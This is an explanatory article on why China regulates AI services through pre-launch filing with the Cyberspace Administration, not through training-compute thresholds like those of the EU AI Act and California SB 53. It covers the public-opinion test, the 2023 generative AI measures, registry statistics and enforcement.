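# Why China regulates AI services by filing rather than by training compute

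## What filing and training-compute thresholds are

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly at the point where a company offers a service to the public. If a service such as a chatbot or an image generator could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must submit documents about it to the internet regulator and receive a public number before opening it to Chinese users. This procedure is called *beian* (备案), usually translated as filing. The European Union and California instead base their rules for the most advanced AI models on how much computation went into training the model. China's main rules on AI services contain no training-compute threshold.

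Both tests are legal triggers, meaning conditions that determine who owes a duty and when it begins. They do not determine what the duty requires. A legislature could demand the same safety test of every chatbot open to the public, or only of the developers of very large models. California's statute sets out the two matters separately, defining the companies it covers in one section and listing what they must publish and report in the sections that follow.

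A developer trains a model, while a provider offers a service to users, using its own model or someone else's. Filing requirements apply to providers, whereas a compute threshold applies to the model's training.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. It differs from computing speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 over a week. The two quantities are easy to confuse, and a 2024 SecurityWeek news report, *How Do You Know When AI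 is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, misreported a legal threshold of 10^26 total operations as 10^26 operations per second.

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The six comes from the two halves of a training step. The model first processes a token, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need an adjusted count.

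Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^23, FLOP. A successor with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, would take a hundred times as much, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A company can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. A thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, would take about three and a half days to train the smaller model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, with an error margin of 30%. Heim and Koessler think the choice of method matters little, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing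 about fourfold a year.

The choice of which computation to count matters more. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities. In 2024 they wrote that later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much computation as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Lawmakers in California and the EU chose to count more. California includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. The EU also includes the computation a developer uses to generate its own private training data, including samples it discards.

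The EU count leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another, it also leaves out the training of the "parent" model. A small model can therefore learn from a very large one without the large one's training compute being added to its own total.

### Why some lawmakers count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model warrants extra duties. Much of its appeal is that developers can estimate the total before a training run begins, because they reserve chips and plan the run well in advance. A model's abilities can't be tested until it has been trained, and its number of users is unknown until release. Regulators therefore have few other numbers for identifying a powerful model before it reaches the public.

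Training compute also gives some indication of capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts data it has not seen, and better prediction tends to go with broader ability. Compute combines model size and the quantity of data in one number, which the European Commission considers an advantage because one threshold can then replace two. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law, defended the same 10^26 threshold in an earlier bill as a clear way to exempt models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm, according to SecurityWeek.

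Compute is not a measure of danger, and those who defend its use in regulation do not treat it as one. Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". They propose that regulators use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then use the results to decide which safeguards to require. The Commission likewise calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and has kept the option of changing its approach.

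### The thresholds in the EU and California

The line in the EU's AI Act stands at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it has "high-impact capabilities", on a level with the most advanced models, and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. The larger of the two invented models above would cross this line. (The smaller one would pass only a much lower mark, 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all.)

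The company that places the model on the EU market must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The company must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can contest the classification, but it bears the burden of proof, cannot use the safeguards it has built as grounds for exemption, and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also apply the same classification to a model below the threshold if it judges that model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it.

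These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act, still puts the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general model that people can adapt to many tasks, trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who starts a training run intending to use that much compute becomes a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a basic report on the model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate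 authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following in 2027, according to the National Law Review. California still has to decide how to implement it, including which companies it should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The law also faces federal opposition from a Justice Department task force that targets California's AI laws, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

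### What filing means in Chinese law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national authority for the internet and online content, receives the documents. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, describes the CAC as the principal AI regulator. The CAC led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, runs filing and security assessment, and coordinates enforcement. Other ministries remain responsible for their own fields. The police, for example, handle AI-enabled fraud. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included failure to file.

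Chinese agencies used filing long before they applied it to algorithms. On paper, a filing puts prescribed information on record so that the authority knows who is doing what and can check on them later, whereas a licence is a permission, and the activity is unlawful until the authority grants it.

In AI, filing is in practice much closer to a licence than to the notice the English word suggests. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, classify the Chinese system as pre-market approval. The developer of a large model submits papers online, then goes through repeated in-person consultations and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this offline stage. Companies can hardly skip it, though, because one that does not complete filing may be unable to launch, or may face a forced takedown, fines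 and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the individuals responsible.

Registration (*dengji*, 登记) is a lighter procedure. Local offices run it for applications that call a model that has already gone through filing. It is mainly for record-keeping, and the authorities do not examine the substance beforehand.

The rules that require filing rank fairly low in the Chinese legal order. Among the relevant instruments, national laws passed by the legislature rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, and then departmental rules from ministries and bodies such as the CAC. A 2022 departmental rule first made algorithm filing binding, and later departmental rules extended the duty to synthetic media and generative AI. Despite their rank, these rules bind companies, and Pi and colleagues describe them as the main instruments agencies use to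 set and enforce duties day to day.

The national laws that rank above the filing rules cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information in general. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but it set no detailed duties for companies.

Technical standards supply the detail. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory within their area. Those with the prefix GB/T are only recommendations, but regulators and companies widely use them to judge whether a service complies with the rules. Pi and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard on the safety of generative AI services as the de facto benchmark for large-model filing. Chinese regulators can therefore change a good deal without a vote in the legislature, and they could introduce a compute threshold through a departmental rule or a standard.

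### The triggers compared

The same company can meet one kind of trigger and not the other. A Chinese laboratory could train a very large model, use it only for internal research and not have to file, because the rules on generative AI exclude research and development that the public cannot access. In California, the same laboratory would become a frontier developer as soon as it started the training run. A small company with a modest chatbot falls below both compute thresholds, but in China it may have to file before launching the chatbot.

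| Trigger | What is counted | When the duty begins | Who owes it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing in China | No quantity; the test is whether a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before public launch, in practice | The provider of the service | Research and internal use closed to the public, whatever the model's size |
| EU AI Act | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing the line or foreseeing it, possibly during training | The company that places the model on the EU market | Models at or below the line, unless the Commission designates them; models whose makers rebut the presumption |
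| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations, later modifications included | Coverage begins with the training run; most reports fall due at release or after an incident | The developer, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Models at or below the line, however many people use them |

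## The algorithm registry and its public-opinion test

China's legal test for filing is whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The CAC wrote this test for online news and social media, years before China had binding rules on algorithms, and has since reused it for one technology after another.

### The 2018 provisions

An early version of the wording appears in the CAC's 2017 rules for online news providers. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, translated them as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). Before adding a function with "a news or public opinion nature or social mobilization capabilities", a provider had to assess the security risks itself and then ask the CAC or a local office for an official assessment.

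In November 2018 the CAC dropped the reference to news and applied the test to internet information services in general. The new provisions required companies to inspect themselves more often. Rogier Creemers, who translated them for DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), pointed out that they placed no new limits on what people could post.

Article 2 lists the services that meet the test:

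- forums, blogs and microblogs
- chat rooms and communication groups
- public accounts (channels that people and organisations run inside apps such as WeChat)
- short videos and live streaming
- information sharing
- mini-apps, which are small programs that run inside a larger app

A second clause adds any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or can mobilize people to take part in particular activities.

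A provider on the list must carry out a security assessment when it launches the service and again after certain changes, such as new technology that alters the service or marked growth in its user base. The provisions give no figure for that growth. They also mention changes in "basic resource allocation", a phrase broad enough to include computing hardware. But user growth and resource changes count only if they lead to a major change in the service's public-opinion attributes or mobilising capacity.

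The assessment deals mostly with users and what they post. It covers how the company checks users' real identities, what logs it keeps, and its measures against unlawful content and "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". It also covers the company's arrangements for helping the police and state security bodies. The company sends its report to the local CAC office and the police, before launch if the service is new. Officials review the report and can also inspect the company on site.

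### How the phrase reached AI

The first AI rules to use the phrase were the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC issued with three other agencies. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the full text. The rules are broader than their name suggests, applying to algorithms that rank posts, filter search results or assign orders to delivery drivers. They also covered "generative or synthetic" algorithms months before the release of ChatGPT.

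Most duties in the 2022 rules apply to every provider that uses such algorithms, whether or not it meets the public-opinion test. For instance, providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must not use people's buying habits to charge them unfairly different prices. Only providers that meet the test must also file and carry out a security assessment. For the assessment, the rules refer providers to "relevant State regulations", without defining the phrase again.

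The rules also require regulators to sort providers into grades. The criteria include public-opinion attributes, the type of content, how far the algorithm interferes with what users do, the importance of the data and the number of users, but not computing power.

Rules on deep synthesis, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media, took effect on 10 January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws, use the same public-opinion test in Articles 19 and 20. Providers whose services meet the test must file under the procedure in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and assess new products or functions.

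The deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. A company can therefore have to file even if it has no direct contact with the public, though the duty still comes from supplying a service rather than training a model. The rules also require app stores to check whether a deep synthesis service has completed its assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that do not comply with the rules. Article 17 of the Generative AI Measures repeated the public-opinion test later in 2023.

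The 2018, 2022 and deep synthesis rules all cite the general measures on internet information services as part of their legal basis. In July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding those measures from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

### What goes into an entry

A company files through a CAC website in two stages. It first submits information about itself, and can file the algorithm only after officials approve this information, according to the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The first stage requires a business licence and the identity documents of the company's legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm.

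The filing itself rests on four documents:

1. a signed undertaking
2. an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security
3. a self-assessment report
4. the text that the company proposes to make public

Pi and colleagues found that the CAC provides seven self-assessment templates, one for each category of algorithm. The templates for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. Companies must also describe where users encounter the algorithm in the product, how many people use the product each month and how it protects minors. The fields that Pi and colleagues list do not include training compute.

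In *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) worked out more of the form from screenshots in the registry's user manual. A company must name each dataset it used to train the model, whether open-source or its own, and give the source. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies were handing over their algorithms or code, although some observers had assumed this.

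Under the 2022 rules, a provider must file within ten working days of launching the service. TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China’s new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) reports that the CAC repeated this deadline in a notice the day before the rules took effect. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number. The provider must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry, and must report any change to the filed information within ten working days. If a provider fails to file, the authorities warn it and order it to correct the matter. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

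The public sees very little of what a company files. A public entry gives the names of the algorithm, company and product, the category, the purpose, the filing number and a short account of how the algorithm works. Only the regulator sees the list of datasets and the self-assessment report. The first 30 entries, which the CAC published in August 2022, included one for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. According to the entry, the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed this.

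It is unclear how much officials can do with the fuller version. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

### The register in numbers

The CAC publishes entries in batches, as Word documents that can't be searched together. One batch of deep synthesis algorithms in August 2024 contained 487 entries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024). Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities in the data published as of November 2025.

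Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20.0%. Almost all the growth since mid-2023 came from these two categories. Both are broader than their English labels, because the Chinese term is "generative or synthetic", which can cover voice cloning and face swapping as well as chatbots.

About three-quarters of the entities had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing with 14. Together they accounted for less than 2% of the register. A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover only a few of the 3,787 entities.

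The total may overstate how many services the law requires to file, because some local governments pay companies for filing. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. A company unsure whether the test applies to it may therefore have a good reason to file anyway.

The CAC publishes a separate list of generative AI services that have gone through large-model filing or the lighter registration procedure. In the first two months of 2026, it added 48 filed services and 46 registered applications or functions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

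### Whether filing is a gate to the market

Pi and colleagues studied what algorithm registers do in practice besides making information public. They compared China's register with the British government's, using 17 official Chinese documents, nine British ones and the published entries. For each country they examined the register's aims and legal basis, who must register, what information they must give, and how the authorities publish and update it.

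The British register covers algorithms that public bodies use. Each body describes its own tools and publishes the full record. No regulator reviews the records or can stop a tool that has none. In 2022, for instance, the police registered a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse and promised to assess its impact before deploying it. The entry still had no impact assessment in 2025, although other sources showed that the police had paused the project.

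China's register, by contrast, controls entry to the market, so Pi and colleagues class it as pre-market approval. Some of the difference comes from the choice of countries, since China's register covers private companies and Britain's covers the government's own tools. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's lack of penalties would mean something different in a register for private companies.

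The wording of the 2022 rules does not fit this finding well. A provider may file up to ten working days after it starts the service, and officials are to grant a filing number if the documents are complete. As written, the process is closer to giving notice than to asking permission.

Other requirements make the filing more than a notice. The 2018 provisions require a security assessment report before launch, regardless of the filing deadline. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app.

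Large-model filing is stricter still. Under the procedure the Guangzhou government describes, a model that passes the provincial CAC office's tests goes to the national CAC for a second review, and the company receives a filing number only if the model passes both. Pi and colleagues describe ordinary algorithm filing as a procedural check and large-model filing as a review of substance. Their finding is therefore strongest for chatbots and other generative services, and weaker for services such as video-app feeds. They also worked from public documents, so they could not observe how closely officials check what companies submit.

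Specialists have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing, even for generative AI. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* presents both views. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing.

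Chinese legal scholars also disagree about the legal nature of filing, according to *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), an article on the filing duty for recommendation algorithms. 刘 would class filing as an "administrative fact", roughly an official act that does not itself grant or remove a right. This classification fits poorly with large-model filing, where a company that fails the review has to change its documents or its model and apply again.

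### What the phrase leaves open

Pi and colleagues write that the regulations do not explicitly define the public-opinion test. This is true of the 2022 and deep synthesis rules, which use the phrase without explaining it. The list in the 2018 provisions comes closest to a definition, but it describes the services "named in these Regulations", and the later rules do not formally adopt it.

In *企业如何正确认识算法备案*, a law firm's guide to filing, 王 and 杨 nevertheless quote the list to explain which companies have to file. They advise clients to read the test broadly, because any company that offers an information service to the public may fall within it. Pi and colleagues likewise found that in practice filing covers all AI services open to the public, including image generators and APIs (connections that let other software use a model).

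The list clearly covers an algorithm that selects videos in a short-video app. A chatbot is harder to classify because it answers one person at a time and gives that person no audience, so it is not obviously a forum or a channel for public opinion. It could count as "information sharing", or fall under the second clause as a service that can move the public to act.

That second clause is itself vague. DigiChina translates it as the capacity to "incite" the public, while China Media Project uses "engage social participation in particular activities". The Chinese verb, 发动, is closer to "mobilise" and does not imply anything unlawful. The clause does not limit the activities to political ones, so read literally, it could cover a service that draws crowds to a sale.

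The test also has no minimum number of users or other figure that a small company with a new chatbot could check itself against. Even if the company decides that the test does not apply, the 2018 provisions allow the CAC's local offices and the police to demand a security assessment by written notice.

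## The 2023 measures on generative AI services

Providers of chatbots, image generators and similar services in China file under the Generative AI Measures. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. According to Order No. 15 (2023), which issued the final text, the CAC approved it on 23 May with the agreement of six other agencies: the ministries for education, science, industry and the police, the state planning commission and the broadcasting regulator. All seven signed the order on 10 July, and the Measures took effect on 15 August.

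### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues translated the draft for DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). AGORA provides the final text in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), written for the law firm Zhong Lun, sets the Chinese texts of the draft and final measures side by side.

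| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the mainland public (Art. 2) | Using generative AI to serve the mainland public, with an express exemption for other development and use (Art. 2) |
| Assessment and filing | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services that meet the public-opinion test (Art. 17) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
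| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report it to the authorities; no deadline (Art. 14) |
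| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics or social morality (Art. 19) | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service for illegal activity, keep records and report it (Art. 14) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Information for regulators | Data sources, scale, type and quality, labelling rules, underlying algorithms and technical systems (Art. 17) | A similar but shorter list, which the provider must explain during inspections (Art. 19) |

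The changes on accuracy mattered most to companies that were already building chatbots. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that read as fluently as true ones. 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how the text changed, points out that a strict reading of the draft would have allowed no hallucinations. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the final version as a move towards a negligence standard, under which a provider has to take reasonable care but a false answer does not by itself put it in breach.

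The final text drops the draft's requirement that providers collect users' real identities, but 川島 does not count this as a major change because the Cybersecurity Law has its own real-name rule. Dropping the draft's ban on profiling users from what they type was a more substantial concession.

The agencies also added duties for providers, which must now sign service agreements with their registered users and give inspectors technical and data support. A provider that builds on someone else's foundation model must make sure that the model comes from a lawful source. Under a new Article 20, if a service supplied from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice could mean blocking it.

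### The exemption for non-public use

Under the third paragraph of Article 2, the Measures do not apply when industry associations, companies, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies or professional bodies develop or use generative AI without offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China.

Under this rule, a bank that trains a model for its own analysts has no obligations under the Measures, however large the model is. Neither does a Chinese company whose chatbot is open only to users abroad. If the bank puts its model into an app for mainland customers, it becomes a provider. It must then follow the rules on training data and labelling (tagging examples for a model to learn from), even though they concern work done before launch. A company that hopes to launch a product therefore has reason to follow these rules from the start.

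How much the exemption narrowed the draft depends on how one reads a sentence in the Chinese draft. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, the draft covers the development and use of generative AI products "and" the provision of services to the public. This wording suggests that developing a product would have been enough for the rules to apply. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules apply only to someone who develops or uses such products *in order to* serve the public. On that reading, the exemption in the final text mostly clarified the draft's scope.

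Companies took the doubt seriously. In *平衡与发展*, a note for the law firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) credit the change to public comments on the draft. They write that the change greatly lightens the compliance burden at the research stage and reassures the many firms that wanted to use generative AI internally to make staff more productive.

The Measures do not define "the public". Providers include anyone who supplies a generative AI service through an API, so a company can be covered without running its own app. The text is less clear on whether a model supplied only to business customers counts as a public service. Angela Huyue Zhang treats applications intended for enterprises as exempt. But the test in Article 2 is whether the mainland public receives the service, and a business customer may well pass the model's output on to the public.

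### Article 17 and the public-opinion test

The draft would have required a security assessment and algorithm filing before any generative AI product served the public. It cited the 2018 provisions, which have the public-opinion test in their title, but applied the requirements whether or not a particular service met that test. Under Article 17 of the final text, a provider must carry out the assessment and file only if its service meets the test.

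On paper, this creates a middle group of services that are open to the public but do not meet the test. Their providers must follow the rules on content, training data, labels and complaints, but do not have to file. Angela Huyue Zhang considers this a significant relief, especially for start-ups and other firms with small legal budgets.

Pi and colleagues found that filing covers all AI services open to the public, so the middle group may be nearly empty in practice. 川島 describes Article 17 as keeping the draft's rule. That is wrong about the text, because the draft did not contain Article 17's condition, but it may be closer to what a company applying today would experience.

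### Core socialist values

Article 4 sets the content rules, and they apply whether or not a service has to file. It opens by requiring everyone who provides or uses generative AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party promotes twelve of these: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. So broad a list gives an engineer little to work with. The prohibitions that follow are more specific. A service must not generate content that:

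- incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangers national security and interests or harms the country's image
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability
- promotes terrorism, extremism, or ethnic hatred or discrimination
- is violent or obscene
- is false and harmful

The agencies loosened this clause too, though less than the rest. The draft required generated content to "reflect" the core values, which could have meant that every answer had to express them. It also banned all false information and anything that might disturb the economic or social order. The final text drops the ban on disturbing economic order and ties the prohibitions to content that laws and administrative regulations already forbid. 川島 considers this more predictable for companies. However, the final text adds a prohibition on harming the country's image,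 which was not in the draft.

Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible as a "producer" of online content. If a user gets a chatbot to write a forbidden text, the company cannot defend itself by saying it only transmitted someone else's words. This helps explain why the procedure before filing tests a model's answers so closely.

In *China's New AI Regulations*, written three days after the draft came out, Irene Zhang (2023) doubted that the CAC could enforce such rules. Chinese censors still did part of their work manually, and a few months earlier they had struggled with the volume of protest footage online. Many of the Chinese lawyers whose reactions she followed shared her doubts.

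### Computing power in the Measures

Neither version uses a model's size or training compute to decide who has obligations. The final text never mentions a model's number of parameters. The Chinese word for computing power, 算力, occurs three times, all in Article 6, which is about promoting the industry and treats computing power as something China needs more of. The article encourages companies to share computing resources, use them efficiently and adopt "safe and reliable" chips and computing power.

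Scale (规模) comes up once, in Article 19. If inspectors ask, a provider must explain the sources, scale and type of its training data. An official could combine that figure with a model's parameter count to estimate its training compute, using the formula given earlier. But the duty to explain applies to providers of every size, and no consequence follows from a large number. (Readers of the English version may miss both passages, because the translation that AGORA reproduces has "algorithm resources" for one mention of computing power and "models" for scale.)

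The government's question-and-answer text on the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, states that they govern generative AI *services*. However, Articles 3 and 16 call for regulation "by type and grade" and assign the detailed rules to the responsible agencies. The articles do not specify how to set the grades, so an agency could base them on compute without contradicting the text.

### Why the text became milder

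Officials have explained the final version only in general terms. The question-and-answer text presents the Measures as carrying out a line from a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on 28 April 2023, midway through the comment period. The line called for attention to developing general AI, creating an environment that favours innovation, and preventing risks. 川島 notes that it puts development and innovation before risk, and thinks it very likely that the leadership had the CAC's draft in mind.

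At a conference at Renmin University about two weeks after the draft appeared, a vice-president of Baidu, the search company that had just launched its own chatbot, argued that the accuracy rule conflicted with how generative AI works. She wanted regulators to concentrate on illegal uses in the early years. An engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry made a similar criticism of the rules on training data and output. The engineer's objection is more telling because the ministry later signed the final text. Both speakers objected to what the draft required, and the criticisms that 川島 quotes do not address whether a public service was the right trigger for regulation.

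The signatures are further evidence of bargaining within the government. The CAC, which grew out of the Party's propaganda system, issued the draft alone. Six more agencies signed the final text, which also recognises each agency's authority in its own field and adds a law on scientific and technological progress to its legal basis. Angela Huyue Zhang concludes that the Measures look like a compromise after intense negotiations, in which the officials who favoured AI development gained the upper hand.

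This account is plausible, but she and 川島 infer much of it from the timing and from comparing the two texts. It explains the softer duties better than it explains the choice of trigger, because the CAC's first draft already covered services to the public and relied on filing. The later bargaining narrowed that approach without replacing it. Whether the narrowing amounts to industrial policy is a separate question that belongs with the other explanations for filing.

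### Filing and registration

A company that wants to launch a generative AI service in China now files the service if it runs on the company's own model, or completes a lighter registration if it directly calls a filed model, by API or otherwise. The Measures mention filing but not registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes both in its regular notices, most recently in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

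Filing is a heavier procedure than registration, and it applies to models that are new to the regulator, whatever their size. If a publisher builds a homework helper on a large company's filed chatbot model, the publisher registers, and the national regulator does not review the model again. If the publisher trains and uses its own model, it has to file, even if that model is far smaller than the chatbot company's.

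Once the application is live, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Anyone can then check whether a service uses a filed model.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. The table shows how the totals grew. The 2024 figure comes from 川島, and the June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The April total is the June total minus the additions that the CAC announced for May and June, and the August total is the October total minus those for September and October.

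| Date | Filed | Registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | – |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings roughly quadrupled in 22 months. Registrations have recently grown faster, and September and October added 224 registrations and 133 filings. One likely reason is that more companies are building products on models that others have already filed. The totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many of these services are still running. They also exclude the much larger algorithm registry.

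### Models that run on a phone

In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services running on mobile phones had completed filing. The best known was Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Three more phone services followed in September and October.

An on-device model runs on the phone's own chip, so the user's text does not have to reach a company server. The model also has to fit into the phone's memory, which keeps it small. Training a hypothetical model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The developer would have to train it on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

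Neither a model's small size nor where it runs exempts such a service from China's rules. The Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a generative AI service, and they contain no provision on where the model runs. The filings also suggest that the authorities read the public-opinion test broadly. A tool that rewrites an email on someone's phone has no audience of its own, yet phone services of this general kind go through the same procedure as a chatbot with millions of users.

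川島 cites a January 2025 press report that Apple could not offer Apple Intelligence in China because the government in effect barred foreign AI. No published rule contains such a ban, and Article 20 is written on the assumption that foreign services may reach Chinese users.

### Penalties and enforcement

Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Criminal conduct leads to prosecution.

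The draft would also have allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which Irene Zhang put at about $1,500 to $15,000, but the agencies removed them from the final text. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Article 17 cites for the filing procedure, still contain a fine of the same size for failing to file. A fine of that size is trivial to a large company compared with losing the Chinese market.

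The best-documented enforcement went through the companies that control access to users. Angela Huyue Zhang recounts that by February 2023, before the draft existed, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Around the start of August, about two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese app store, and Zhang writes that it was ordered to do so.

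The legal basis for these removals may have been the app-store checks in the deep synthesis rules. The removals were not penalties under Article 21, which was not yet in force. The CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications still targets unfiled services.

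## What a service must show before it is filed

Before a company can file a generative AI service, it has to show that the training data and the service's answers contain little forbidden content. The details are in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. (The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so some translations have "security requirements".)

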